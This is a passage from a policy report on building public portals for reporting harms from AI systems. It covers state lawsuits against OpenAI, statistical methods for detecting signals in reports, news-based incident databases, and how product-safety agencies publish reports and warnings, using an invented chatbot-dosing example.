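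OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, that no system can be perfect, and that it will add more safeguards. It wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and the Associated Press notes that the states' allegations may all concern earlier events. The states doubt that the current version is any safer. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

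The eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Florida, which sued in June, also seeks damages on behalf of its residents and an end to the practices it calls deceptive, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that the state has asked the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe.

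These lawsuits could achieve changes that no single family could afford to pursue. In August, Meta agreed to stronger child safety measures in an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. A court order requiring ChatGPT to give better medical answers would protect parents who never complained. Evidence that becomes public in a state's case could also help people bring their own lawsuits.

A state's lawsuit doesn't automatically compensate anyone. Penalties normally go to the government, and damages won on residents' behalf reach a particular family only if the judgment or settlement provides for it. The state also decides when to settle and on what terms. A family that needs money for a child's treatment will usually have to bring its own claim, and it should ask a lawyer about deadlines instead of waiting for the state to win. Dozens of private lawsuits against OpenAI are under way.

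### What the parent is likely to get

If the parent caught the wrong dose by checking the packet, the family has no injury to claim for. The best realistic result is a correction to the chatbot, and the parent may not find out about it unless the company replies or the portal tests the answer again.

If the child took the medicine and recovered after a short hospital visit, the parent probably still won't get compensation through a court, because expert evidence on what caused the illness could easily cost more than the family lost. The company might offer a small payment, or only an explanation. A cheap independent review, like those many industries offer for small consumer disputes, would help this parent more than a new right to sue.

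A lawsuit becomes more worthwhile if the injury is serious or lasting. Medical records could show what the child swallowed and how it affected them, and the conversation could link the dose to the chatbot. In the EU, the new directive could help the family obtain the company's records if it covers the product. Even a strong case may end in a settlement years later, and a confidential settlement could keep other parents from learning about the fault.

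A portal can't decide the claim, but it could give the parent a file containing:

- a dated copy of the original report and the saved conversation;
- the date on which the portal asked the company to preserve its logs, and the company's reply;
- the results of any independent test, with the exact questions, settings and model version;
- the number of similar reports the company had received through the portal before the child fell ill;
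- a record of when the company said it had fixed the fault, and whether a later test confirmed it.

The number of earlier reports could be especially valuable, because a company may call one wrong dose an unforeseeable error, but that is harder to believe if the portal had already forwarded thirty reports about the same medicine. The file should show which reports the portal has confirmed, since all thirty might come from people repeating the same viral post. The portal should also remove other families' names before sharing anything.

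This works only if the portal keeps the evidence long enough. If it deletes reports after a year to protect privacy, a family that sues in the second year will find that the report it needs is gone. The portal could avoid this by asking the parent at the start whether to keep the report for a possible claim, and still delete everyone else's data on schedule.

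## Finding patterns in the reports

Thirty earlier reports about the same fever medicine could help a family show that a developer knew of a fault, but they wouldn't show how often the chatbot gives a wrong dose or whether it does so more often than its competitors. A verified report proves that a failure can happen. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that reports can reveal rare, severe failures that testing before release missed. Verified reports, with duplicates removed, also give a minimum number of harms. To estimate a rate, an analyst needs to know how many people used the product and what share of the harms people reported, and a portal will rarely have either figure.

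### The missing denominator

Suppose two chatbots harm their users equally often, but people report the harm at different rates. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 10 million |
| Harms | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harms per 1,000 users | 1 | 1 |
| Share of harms reported | 5% | 0.5% |
| Reports | 50 | 50 |
| Reports per million users | 50 | 5 |

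Suppose products A and B receive the same number of reports, but B has ten times as many users and both harm users at the same rate. Someone who sees only the reports would think the two products had done equal harm, although B has done ten times as much. Someone who also knows the number of users would see ten times as many reports per user for A and might wrongly conclude that A is ten times as dangerous. Perhaps A just has a more visible "report" button. A regulator that ranked companies by reports per user would then punish the one that made reporting easy.

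The number of users is also a crude denominator, because some people ask a chatbot about medicine every day and others never do. For reports of wrong doses, the best denominator is the number of questions about children's doses, which only the developer could count.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* tries to estimate both harm and use from public data. Its main example is conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Using OpenAI's figures, web traffic and user numbers, it estimates that chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The total grew faster, from about 4 million to 12 million. Because the number of harmful conversations rose by two thirds while their share fell from about 60% to 33%, a journalist could accurately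 report either that chatbots were doing more harm or that they were getting safer.

These rough estimates assume that OpenAI's rates apply to every other chatbot, including the companion apps popular with teenagers. After allowing for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm figures and 1.5 in the others, the framework gave only a 59% probability that use had risen while harm per conversation had fallen.

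### How drug-safety offices look for signals

Drug-safety offices have dealt with missing denominators for decades. They can't use voluntary reports to calculate how often a medicine causes a rash, because many patients never report one. Instead they look for a medicine and a reaction that appear together in the reports more often than expected. They call this a signal and then investigate it.

One of the simplest tools is the **proportional reporting ratio**. It is the share of a product's reports that concern a given problem, divided by the same share for all other products combined.

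Suppose a portal has 200 reports on one chatbot, 40 of them about medical advice, and 1,200 reports on all other products, 60 of them about medical advice. Medical advice makes up 40/200 = 0.20 of the chatbot's reports and 60/1,200 = 0.05 of the others, a ratio of 4. A common rule of thumb in drug safety is to flag a ratio of at least 2 if there are three or more reports and a statistical test indicates that chance is an unlikely explanation. This example easily meets that rule, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.8 to 5.8 for the ratio.

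The ratio can be calculated without knowing how many people use the chatbot. If this chatbot's users were half as likely to report problems of any kind, the portal would have 20 medical reports out of 100, and the ratio would still be 4.

But a ratio of 4 doesn't mean that the chatbot gives four times as many wrong doses, or that its answers made anyone ill. People may ask it more medical questions than they ask other products. A newspaper may have written about one wrong answer and prompted other users to report theirs. Several of the 40 reports may describe the same viral screenshot.

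Other complaints can hide a real signal too. If a price rise brings in 600 complaints about the chatbot's billing, medical advice drops to 40 of 800 reports, or 5%, and the ratio falls to 1, even though the chatbot's medical answers haven't changed. Staff should calculate the ratio with and without billing complaints, and read reports of serious harm whatever the ratio is.

Once a signal appears, staff can investigate it by merging duplicate reports, asking this chatbot and its competitors the same medical questions, and asking the developer how many such questions it receives. This could show that the chatbot makes more mistakes than others. Someone would still need to look at a particular child's medical records to establish that a wrong dose made that child ill.

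### How many drug reactions go unreported

Most drug reactions never reach the authorities. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* cites a 2006 estimate that people report only 5% to 10% of them. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a systematic review by Hazell and others, which estimated that about 94% go unreported.

Severe reactions don't reliably reach the authorities either. The same review of hospital practice describes a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. The national monitoring programme had received reports of only 4% of them. At one Australian centre, by contrast, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs had a report on file.

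That range is too wide to convert reports into harms by multiplying by a standard number. Fifty reports would represent about 70 cases at the Australian rate and 1,250 at the Canadian one. Multiplying reports about AI by 17 because 94% of drug reactions go unreported would be even less sound.

A better approach is to measure under-reporting directly. In *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022) compared voluntary reports per 10,000 daily doses sold of two eye medicines with reactions per 10,000 doses in a study that actively monitored patients. An AI portal could ask a few thousand randomly chosen chatbot users whether an answer had harmed them and whether they had told anyone. The survey would still miss harm that people didn't recognise, such as a wrong dose that a parent never noticed.

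### AI medical devices in the American database

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals to report certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, searched the FDA's database for devices that use AI. They linked 823 such devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023.

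Two products accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. One was a laboratory system that identifies microbes, with 319 reports, and the other was a blood glucose monitor that consumers use with an app, with 275. These products may have more faults than others, more users, or manufacturers that report more diligently. The database can't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't record how often people use each device.

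Even a few reports can point to a serious problem. One system for monitoring patients' heart rates remotely had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people.

Many reports also lacked basic facts, and the gaps were larger for AI devices than for devices in general.

| Missing information | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
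| Whether a health professional reported it | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Occupation of the person reporting | 30% | 13% |

Some of the information in the reports was misleading. The database listed two deaths, both among users of the glucose monitor, but neither report linked the death to the device. It listed another case as an injury after a heart analysis wrongly came back negative, but the company later found that a human analyst had made the mistake. An AI portal would avoid some of this confusion if its staff recorded separately whether an AI system was in use and whether it seemed to have caused the harm.

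Even complete forms would miss some faults that appear only across many patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still have worked properly, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the device gives 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong, though no individual patient or doctor would necessarily notice. Babic and colleagues therefore suggest that manufacturers tell the FDA every three months about substantial changes to a device's training data or to the conditions in which people use it, and check its performance across different groups of patients.

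### Detecting harm to a group from individual reports

As with the diagnostic device, one rejection by hiring software proves little, because even fair software turns down most applicants. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that combines individual reports about one system to find groups that the system harms more than others.

The test compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who dealt with the system. Suppose women over 50 make up 10% of an employer's applicants but send 25% of the complaints. The ratio of the two shares is 2.5. The analyst chooses a threshold, β, and uses the test to look for groups whose ratio is above it.

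The ratio can be high because the software harms the group more often, because its members are readier to complain, or both. The relationship is:

*share of reports ÷ share of applicants = relative risk × relative readiness to report*

A group's relative risk is its rate of harm divided by the average rate, and its relative readiness is its number of reports per harm divided by the average number. If no group's relative readiness is more than *b*, a flagged group's relative risk is at least β/*b*. With β = 1.75 and *b* = 1.25, for example, the group suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as average. But if the women over 50 were 2.5 times as ready to complain as the average applicant, the software may not have harmed them more than average.

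The analyst can't work out *b* from the reports alone, and has to estimate it from other evidence or make an assumption. The analyst also needs to know who applied, not just who complained. The basic version of the test assumes that each report is an independent draw from the same mix of people. A campaign that urged one group to complain would break that assumption.

Portal staff would want to repeat the test whenever a report arrives. But if they check many groups many times, chance alone will eventually make one of them look harmed. One version of the test solves this with imaginary bets. For each group, the analyst starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the next report will come from that group. If the group's ratio is below β, the stake shouldn't grow on average. The test flags the group only when its stake reaches the number of groups divided by the acceptable risk of a false alarm.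 With 29 groups and a 10% risk, the stake must reach 290. The chance of ever wrongly flagging any group is then at most 10%, however long the test runs.

Dai and colleagues first tried the method on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They ran the reports through three versions of the test in the order they arrived. Every version flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after between 34 and 111 reports depending on the version and the threshold. Later medical studies had found that young men were the worst affected. The result is impressive, but the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. An office running the test in early 2021 would have needed a hint from doctors or would have had to test many side effects at once.

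The other trial used 2019 data on about 183,000 mortgage applicants at three large American lenders. It looked for groups that lenders often refused despite their healthy finances. Nobody had sent in reports, so the researchers simulated them, using 115 groups and several assumptions about who would complain. At β = 1.2, the betting version needed between 403 and 638 reports on average, and the groups it flagged had a true relative risk of about 1.7. At β = 1.8, it needed between about 4,600 and 16,400. The fastest version was less reliable. In one simulation, where the people with the weakest finances complained the most, the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

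Most AI portals would struggle to get this many reports. South Korea's platform received 387 in nine months across all companies, so a portal would rarely get hundreds about one employer. It might get enough about a vendor whose software many employers use, if staff can identify the vendor. The form would also have to ask for details such as age, sex and ethnicity, which some people won't want to give.

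The test also can't show that a system is fair. If the software harms migrants twice as often as average but they are only half as likely to report it, their share of the reports will match their share of the applicants. The test would find no disparity, and the employer could wrongly present the result as evidence of fairness.

### Databases built from news

When a government has no reports from the public, the easiest substitute is a collection of news stories. The two best-known collections, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, work quite differently.

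| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| How an event enters | People submit articles and other documents, and editors decide what to include | Software gathers news stories, and language models classify them |
| Size | Incident numbers had reached 1697 by September 2026 | About 19,000 incidents and hazards by mid-November 2026 |
| Typical counting problem | One entry may cover many harms | One event may produce several entries |

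The OECD monitor uses a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Models screen about 1,000 AI-related events a day and discard most of them. An article that appears more than four days after the event is likely to become a separate entry. This affects coverage of court cases and follow-up stories, which often come months later.

Duplicates and articles about a problem in general can greatly inflate the monitor's totals. *A pragmatic classification framework* found 77 entries for 2025 about American chatbot users and self-harm. Removing these duplicates and general articles left three individual cases.

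The total also includes many events that nobody would report to a portal. In November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed a forecast that AI could eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years, Norway's limits on new data centres, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components. The models had labelled all three as hazards. In spring 2026, hazards made up more than a third of the total.

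The AI Incident Database has human editors, so it has fewer duplicates, but it depends on a small number of volunteers. By spring 2026, 123 named people had sent 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, so its totals partly reflect what those people were reading. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026), an editor of the database, describes how reports of AI-made videos around Kosovo's election led him to search the country's earlier news. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July came from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs there.

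The growth of the database needs the same caution. Editors added 109 incidents in one three-month period and 148 in the next, an increase of 36%. But many of the events were older, and the editors spent part of both periods searching for cases they had missed.

Atherton's search was useful because the press coverage in these databases is uneven. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database receives only a very small fraction of the incidents reported in the media, almost all from English-language outlets. The United States accounted for 46.9% of the incidents in AIAAIC, another public collection, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). Americans use AI a lot, but they also have a large English-language press that writes about it.

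News outlets also cover some kinds of harm more than others. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that they emphasised social, economic and environmental risks over risks in how people interact with AI, which could include a parent trusting a wrong dose. Harm from hiring software also rarely makes the news, because a rejected applicant usually has no story to tell a reporter. Atherton's 148 incidents included 27 about scams and impersonation but only five about jobs, prices and profiling.

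Even a widely reported incident may be of little use to an engineer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that these databases lack activity logs and details of the system and the tools an agent used. Their records are enough to classify incidents broadly, but usually not to work out why an agent deleted someone's files. They are mainly useful to a portal for examples and early hints. If the portal receives two reports of an unfamiliar fault, staff can search the databases for similar cases in other countries.

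### Who complains, and why the numbers jump

People can report a harm only if they notice it, connect it with an AI system and know where to report it. The person in the deepfake, unlike the job applicant, usually notices and has a strong reason to report it, though shame may stop them. Others don't know the official language well enough to complain, or depend on the employer or agency they would be complaining about. A portal's reports will therefore overrepresent people who are confident, well informed and comfortable with official forms.

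The mix of reports also changes over time, for reasons unrelated to safety. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, which covers 20,854 German reports from 2000 to 2019, lists media attention, new legal requirements and a drug's newness among the possible influences, but concludes that nobody can work out how much each one contributes. In the EU's drug database, the number of reports rose after legal changes in 2012, and most of the increase seems to have come from members of the public reporting reactions that weren't serious.

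The number of reports will probably jump more at AI portals, because they start with so few. If people test chatbots with medical questions in a contest like South Korea's, both the total number of reports and the share about medical advice will rise, and the proportional reporting ratio may flag whichever chatbot is most popular with the contestants.

Staff can limit this problem by asking people how they heard about the portal and by keeping contest entries separate from reports of harm that people suffered. They can also plot reports by both event date and arrival date. If a news story prompts 200 people to report problems from the past year, the reports will spike on the chart by arrival date but spread out over the year on the chart by event date.

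Counting reports is the wrong way to measure some harms. *A pragmatic classification framework* recommends surveys and company data for very common harms, such as sexual deepfakes, and for those that people rarely disclose, such as conversations about self-harm. An anonymous survey of 2,000 randomly chosen teenagers could estimate the share who know of a sexual deepfake of themselves to within about two percentage points, if most of them answered honestly. A portal could not produce that estimate even from thousands of deepfake reports.

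## Publishing warnings that people can act on

Even after portal staff establish that a chatbot gives wrong doses of fever medicine, parents can't protect their children until somebody tells them. An office can publish individual reports soon after they arrive, release anonymised totals, or confirm a fault and then issue a warning. Product safety authorities have done all three for years. They have found it fairly easy to publish information and much harder to get it to the people who need it.

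### How a report becomes public on SaferProducts.gov

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates everyday goods such as toys, furniture and baby carriers. It used to keep most complaints from the public until a recall, if there was one. Consumer Federation of America's *Joint Comments* (2026), written with two other consumer groups, says families kept using products that the manufacturer and the CPSC knew were hazardous, because the law barred the agency from warning them. In 2008 Congress required a public database, and SaferProducts.gov opened in March 2011.

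Users, relatives, bystanders, doctors and public bodies can all send reports. The site's rules, CPSC's *Publicly Available Consumer Product Safety Information Database* (2021), set eight minimum requirements for publication:

- a description of the product;
- the name of the manufacturer or the company that put its brand on the product;
- a description of the harm or the risk of harm;
- the date, at least roughly;
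- the type of person reporting, such as a consumer or a health professional;
- that person's name and postal address, which the CPSC keeps private;
- a statement that the report is true as far as the person knows;
- consent to publication.

A risk of injury is enough, so near misses qualify. Complaints only about price or quality don't.

The CPSC tries to send each complete report to the manufacturer within five business days. It leaves out the reporter's name unless they agreed to share it, and the manufacturer may use their contact details only to check the report. The CPSC then publishes the report within another ten business days. Most reports appear about 15 business days after submission, according to the CPSC's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

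During the wait, the manufacturer can write a comment to appear beside the report. It can also ask the CPSC to remove confidential information, and the agency hides the disputed passage until it decides. A manufacturer that claims the report is seriously inaccurate has to provide evidence. Under the 2021 rules, the CPSC publishes on time even if it is still considering the claim, and corrects or removes any error within seven business days of confirming it, though the underlying statute, reproduced by CustomsMobile, allows it to delay publication by up to five more days.

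Companies rarely raise these objections. CPSC's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Extension of Collection* (2026) estimates that the agency receives 10,078 reports a year, along with 2,584 comments from manufacturers, 191 claims of inaccuracy and 10 requests for confidentiality. Unchallenged reports may still be inaccurate, since preparing a claim of inaccuracy takes nearly three hours and a company may not bother if it expects few people to read the report.

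An AI portal would need to change some of these rules. The CPSC doesn't publish a report if it can't identify the manufacturer, which would exclude many rejected job applicants, who rarely know who supplied the screening software. It also refuses reports from children without a parent's consent, which is a bad rule for teenagers who find sexual deepfakes of themselves. Three weeks is too long to wait when a chatbot may give other families the same wrong dose in the meantime. A portal could send the report to the developer the same day and publish it within a few days if staff can reproduce the fault. The longer wait makes more sense for reports that staff can't check.

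### The company that sued to keep a report out

In 2011 a local government agency in Maryland sent the CPSC a report that linked a baby carrier to the death of a seven-week-old boy. His mother had taken him strawberry picking and noticed he wasn't breathing. According to the Associated Press article *Ergobaby is 'Company Doe' in product safety case*, an investigation found that he had choked on something while in the carrier.

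The manufacturer sued to stop publication, and the judge sealed the case and let the company use the name "Company Doe". In July 2012 he ruled for the company, finding that the report described "no sensible relation" between the death and the use of the carrier. The government appealed but then dropped the appeal. Consumer groups separately challenged the secrecy. An appeals court held that sealing the case had violated the public's right of access under the First Amendment and that the judge should not have allowed the pseudonym, according to Justia's *Company Doe v. Public Citizen* (2014). Ergobaby then identified itself as the manufacturer.

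The company kept the report out of the database, but national news coverage linked its name to the death anyway. It might have attracted less attention by publishing a comment beside the report. Still, the judge's concern was reasonable, because a parent who saw the entry could easily assume that the carrier had suffocated the baby.

Reports about AI will raise the same problem, because a wrong dose is easier to confirm than its effect on a child. A portal could confirm that the AI recommended the wrong dose and state separately that nobody has established whether this made the child ill.

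### A useful site that few people knew about

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested SaferProducts.gov with 37 consumers. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2013) found that none of them had heard of it. Most could do a basic search and follow the instructions for reporting a product, and most said they would use the site again. But some disliked having to register and said it might stop them from finishing a report. Others expected a list of *safe* products. A few suggested renaming it Unsafeproducts.gov, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *Triple Threat?*

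A website called an "AI safety portal" could confuse people in the same way, because it sounds like a place to read about research. "Report harm from AI" would be a clearer name for the page with the form.

The CPSC has since fixed many of the problems the GAO found. It improved the search function in 2015, added the slogan "Report. Search. Protect." in 2018 and finished a redesign in 2020. Far more people use the site to look up products than to report them. In 2017 it had 1.8 million visits and about 732,000 searches, roughly 100 times the number of reports it now receives online each year.

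The number of reports has grown slowly. People sent 12,030 through the site between April 2011 and January 2013, or about 6,600 a year, and the CPSC now estimates about 7,600 online reports a year. Consumer Federation of America points out that nursery products alone send more than 70,000 children under five to American emergency departments each year. The groups want more publicity, forms that work well on phones, support for other languages, and reporting tools on online shops' websites. The CPSC replied in March 2026 that it would consider the suggestions, but that more outreach would depend on its budget.

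Funding may be a problem. Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* reports that former staff fear more than a year of cuts has left the CPSC weaker than ever. The agency's staff examine every report but can't investigate or answer each one.

A report can be useful even if no one has investigated it. A parent can check the database for reports about a baby carrier before buying it, and researchers have sometimes found hazards there before a recall. However, a product with no reports may still be unsafe.

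### Europe's Safety Gate

National authorities in the European Union and three neighbouring countries use the Safety Gate rapid alert system for dangerous products other than food and medicines. Unlike entries on SaferProducts.gov, which start with somebody's report, Safety Gate alerts start with an authority's finding. According to the Irish Health and Safety Authority's page *Safety Gate*, each alert identifies the product, the notifying country, the risk and the measures taken. The authority that sends an alert is responsible for its accuracy.

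Authorities sent a record 4,671 Safety Gate alerts in 2025, according to *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products* (European Commission, 2026). More than a third were about cosmetics. Authorities also reported 5,794 follow-up actions, such as recalling a product, stopping it at the border or ordering a marketplace to remove it. Consumers can report problems on a separate website, the Consumer Safety Gateway.

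Alerts vary in how much they help owners. In a weekly list from March 2026, the European Commission included a Tesco mug whose base could crack when it held a hot drink. The entry describes the mug, the risk of burns and the importer's recall, and links to Tesco's notice for customers. Another entry describes a string of lights that could let in water and start a fire. The only measure listed is that an online marketplace removed the product from sale, which doesn't help people who already own the lights.

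Recall notices are meant to give owners instructions. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/1435* (2024) created a standard EU template for them, in place since December 2024. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, companies don't have to use the template, but the law requires much of its content. The template, the European Commission's *Product Safety Recall*, has sections on why the product is dangerous, what to do, the available remedies and whom to contact. Companies using it are instructed to avoid words that make the risk seem smaller, such as "voluntary", "precautionary" or "in rare situations", and not to mention that nobody has reported an accident.

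Safety Gate could in principle carry an alert about a chatbot. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) say that the EU's general product safety law covers apps and software, including chatbots, and that safety includes mental health. A product must be safe in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, and it is easy to foresee that parents will ask a chatbot about medicine. An authority may therefore be able to act on a chatbot that gives a wrong dose, even if the AI Act doesn't provide a way to do so. But the guidelines aren't binding, and the product safety law doesn't cover services as such, so a developer might argue that its chatbot is a service.

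### A model warning for the fever medicine case

The warning below follows the same pattern. It is an illustration, and the products, dates and events are invented.

| Part of the warning | Text |
|---|---|
| Headline | Do not use the Tansy chatbot to work out a child's dose of fever medicine |
| Service and versions | Tansy on the web and in its phone app, versions 4.1 and 4.2. This affects answers from 10 February to 4 March. The NurseryPal app uses the same model and is still affected. |
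| What goes wrong | Tansy can confuse two strengths of liquid paracetamol and give about twice the correct dose. Too much paracetamol can seriously damage a child's liver. |
| Who is at risk | Any child whose parent or carer uses a dose from Tansy or NurseryPal, including one they wrote down earlier |
| What to do now | If a child may have had too much, call a poison helpline or the emergency number immediately, even if the child seems well. Throw away any dose you saved from these apps. Follow the medicine's own instructions or ask a pharmacist. |
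| Where to report | Use the portal's online form or telephone line. Keep the conversation and the medicine's packet if you can. |
| What the company has changed | On 4 March it stopped Tansy from answering questions about children's doses. It has not yet corrected the model. |
| Status | Portal staff confirmed the fault on 3 March. They will update this warning by 11 March. |

The headline contains the most important instruction because some people will read nothing else. The dates matter more than the version numbers because few parents know which version they used, but many can remember roughly when they asked. The warning also has to name other apps that use the same model, or parents who use NurseryPal will assume it doesn't apply to them.

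The developer would probably like the warning to say how rarely the error occurs. Here the portal can put the test results on a linked page, because checking the packet is so easy for a parent that it is worth doing even if the risk is small. If the advice was to stop using something people depend on, such as an app that describes the street to blind users, the rate should be in the warning itself so that they can decide whether stopping would be more dangerous than continuing.

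Warnings are less useful in the other two cases. Naming a tool that makes sexual deepfakes could bring it new customers, and the person in the image can't protect themselves by avoiding a tool they never used. A job applicant usually can't avoid an employer's software either. But if an authority finds that the software wrongly rejected people, a notice could give past applicants instructions and a deadline for requesting a review.

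### Reasons to withhold or delay

The most common objection to publishing individual reports is that they are unproven. The American financial regulator gave this as one of its reasons for no longer publishing customers' own accounts of their complaints. A company can lose customers because of an unfair report, and a small developer may not recover even if the portal later corrects the report. The SaferProducts.gov rules reduce this risk by giving the company time to respond and favouring corrections over removal. The site also displays a prominent notice that the CPSC doesn't guarantee the reports' accuracy.

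Waiting for proof can also hurt people. ConsumerAffairs' *Injuries from unsafe products surged in 2024* reports that the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, counted 869 injuries linked to products that the CPSC later recalled. Earlier publication might have warned some of the people injured, though others were probably the first to discover the fault.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold the public's reports, because a parent describing a chatbot's answer doesn't know any. The CPSC's estimate of ten confidentiality requests a year suggests that trade secrets are rarely a problem for ordinary products. Developers' own incident reports, however, can reveal how a safeguard works or, as Hoefer warns, help someone who is suing the company. An authority can keep such a report confidential and still publish a short warning about the fault.

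Privacy is harder to protect on an AI portal than on a product site. The CPSC withholds names, identifying photographs, and medical records that it has no consent to publish. But a conversation with a chatbot may reveal someone's illness, marriage and workplace without giving their name. Staff could publish only the question and the faulty answer, and let the person approve the exact text first. They should never publish a sexual deepfake or a link to it.

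Some details would also help people cause the same harm. If a portal explained exactly how a hidden message made a clinic's assistant leak test results, someone could try it on every other clinic with the same software. The developer needs these details immediately, but the clinics only need to know that the assistant can leak records and how to turn it off. The portal could publish the technical details once the developer has fixed the flaw, or on a set date if it still hasn't, so that the developer can't block publication by never fixing it. The portal has no such reason to hide the fever medicine fault, because knowing about it helps parents and is of little use to an abuser.

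### Individual reports, summaries and confirmed warnings

| | Individual reports | Anonymised summaries | Confirmed warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing example | SaferProducts.gov | The UK's annual product safety figures | Safety Gate alerts |
| What a reader can do | Look up a product and judge the accounts | See which kinds of problem are common | Stop using the product or follow other instructions |
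| Typical speed | Days or weeks | Once a year | As soon as an authority has enough evidence |
| Main weakness | Some reports are wrong | Readers can't tell whether their own product is affected | Faults that nobody confirms stay hidden |

Summary figures can help a government decide where to send inspectors, but alone they are of little use to a parent, who needs the name of the product. For example, the *Product Safety Database report 2025 to 2026*, from the UK's product safety regulator, OPSS, counts 2,396 notifications and classes 563 of them as a serious risk. Another 1,074, or 45%, had no risk level because the people who submitted them didn't have to give one.

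A confirmed warning can be short enough that people learn what to do from the headline alone. In one headline, the CPSC (2026) names the brand of an infant walker, tells people to stop using it immediately, and states that the walker violates a mandatory safety standard and that a fall could cause serious injury or death.

The new AI reporting laws mostly require only public summaries or no publication at all. California's emergency office must produce an anonymised summary every year from 1 January 2027, so the first is due next month. It may contain very little, since even the Hugging Face breach didn't meet the law's definition. If there were only two or three incidents, the office would also struggle to describe them usefully without identifying the companies.

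In Europe, the AI Act sends reports of serious incidents to authorities but creates no public collection of them, though product safety law might allow a warning. The American federal practices from October 2026 set up channels for sharing incidents and near misses with three government agencies, not with the public. In Texas, complaints to the attorney general are open to the public, but public access alone doesn't provide a searchable database or a warning.

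An AI portal would probably do best to use all three forms of release for different purposes. Staff would publish individual reports about faults they can reproduce, with the company's comment on each. They would also issue warnings about serious faults. Reports about intimate images, self-harm or individual employers would appear only in summaries, unless the person agreed to publication and the details couldn't identify anyone else. This would cost more than an annual table, mainly because staff would have to try to reproduce the faults.

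### Whether people act on warnings

There is little direct evidence that people act on warnings. The closest common measure is the recall completion rate, which is much higher for American cars than for child seats. This rate counts repairs and similar remedies, but it doesn't show how many owners never saw the notice, how many ignored it, and how many threw the product away. Owners who threw it away may be counted as failures even though they followed the most important advice.

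Sellers don't always act on warnings either. According to the European Commission, the EU's automated search tool scanned more than 1.6 million websites in 2025 and found over 20,800 products on sale that were already listed in Safety Gate. CPSC's *Walmart Reannounces Recall of Mainstays Nine-Drawer Fabric Dressers* (2026) describes dressers that could tip over and kill a child. Walmart distributed some of them after the recall, and liquidators sold them to consumers. A buyer who had read the original recall warning may have had no reason to remember it when a cheap dresser came up for sale later.

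These cases suggest that an authority shouldn't rely on a warning when it can get the hazard removed. If a chatbot runs on the developer's servers, the developer can block questions about children's doses, which protects even parents who never hear of the fault. People who have already received a wrong answer still need the warning.

The developer can reach these people by adding a notice to the affected conversations. A notice on a government website would mainly reach people already looking for one, and there may be almost no such people if AI users resemble the GAO's test group.

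The developer could fairly easily measure whether a notice in the conversation works by sending two clear versions, both with the same emergency advice, to randomly chosen groups of affected users. It could count how many people opened each version, while portal staff phoned a sample to ask what they did next. If most parents opened the notice but kept using the dose they had written down, the wording would need to change. If most never opened it, the developer should try a phone notification or a text message before anyone revised the wording.
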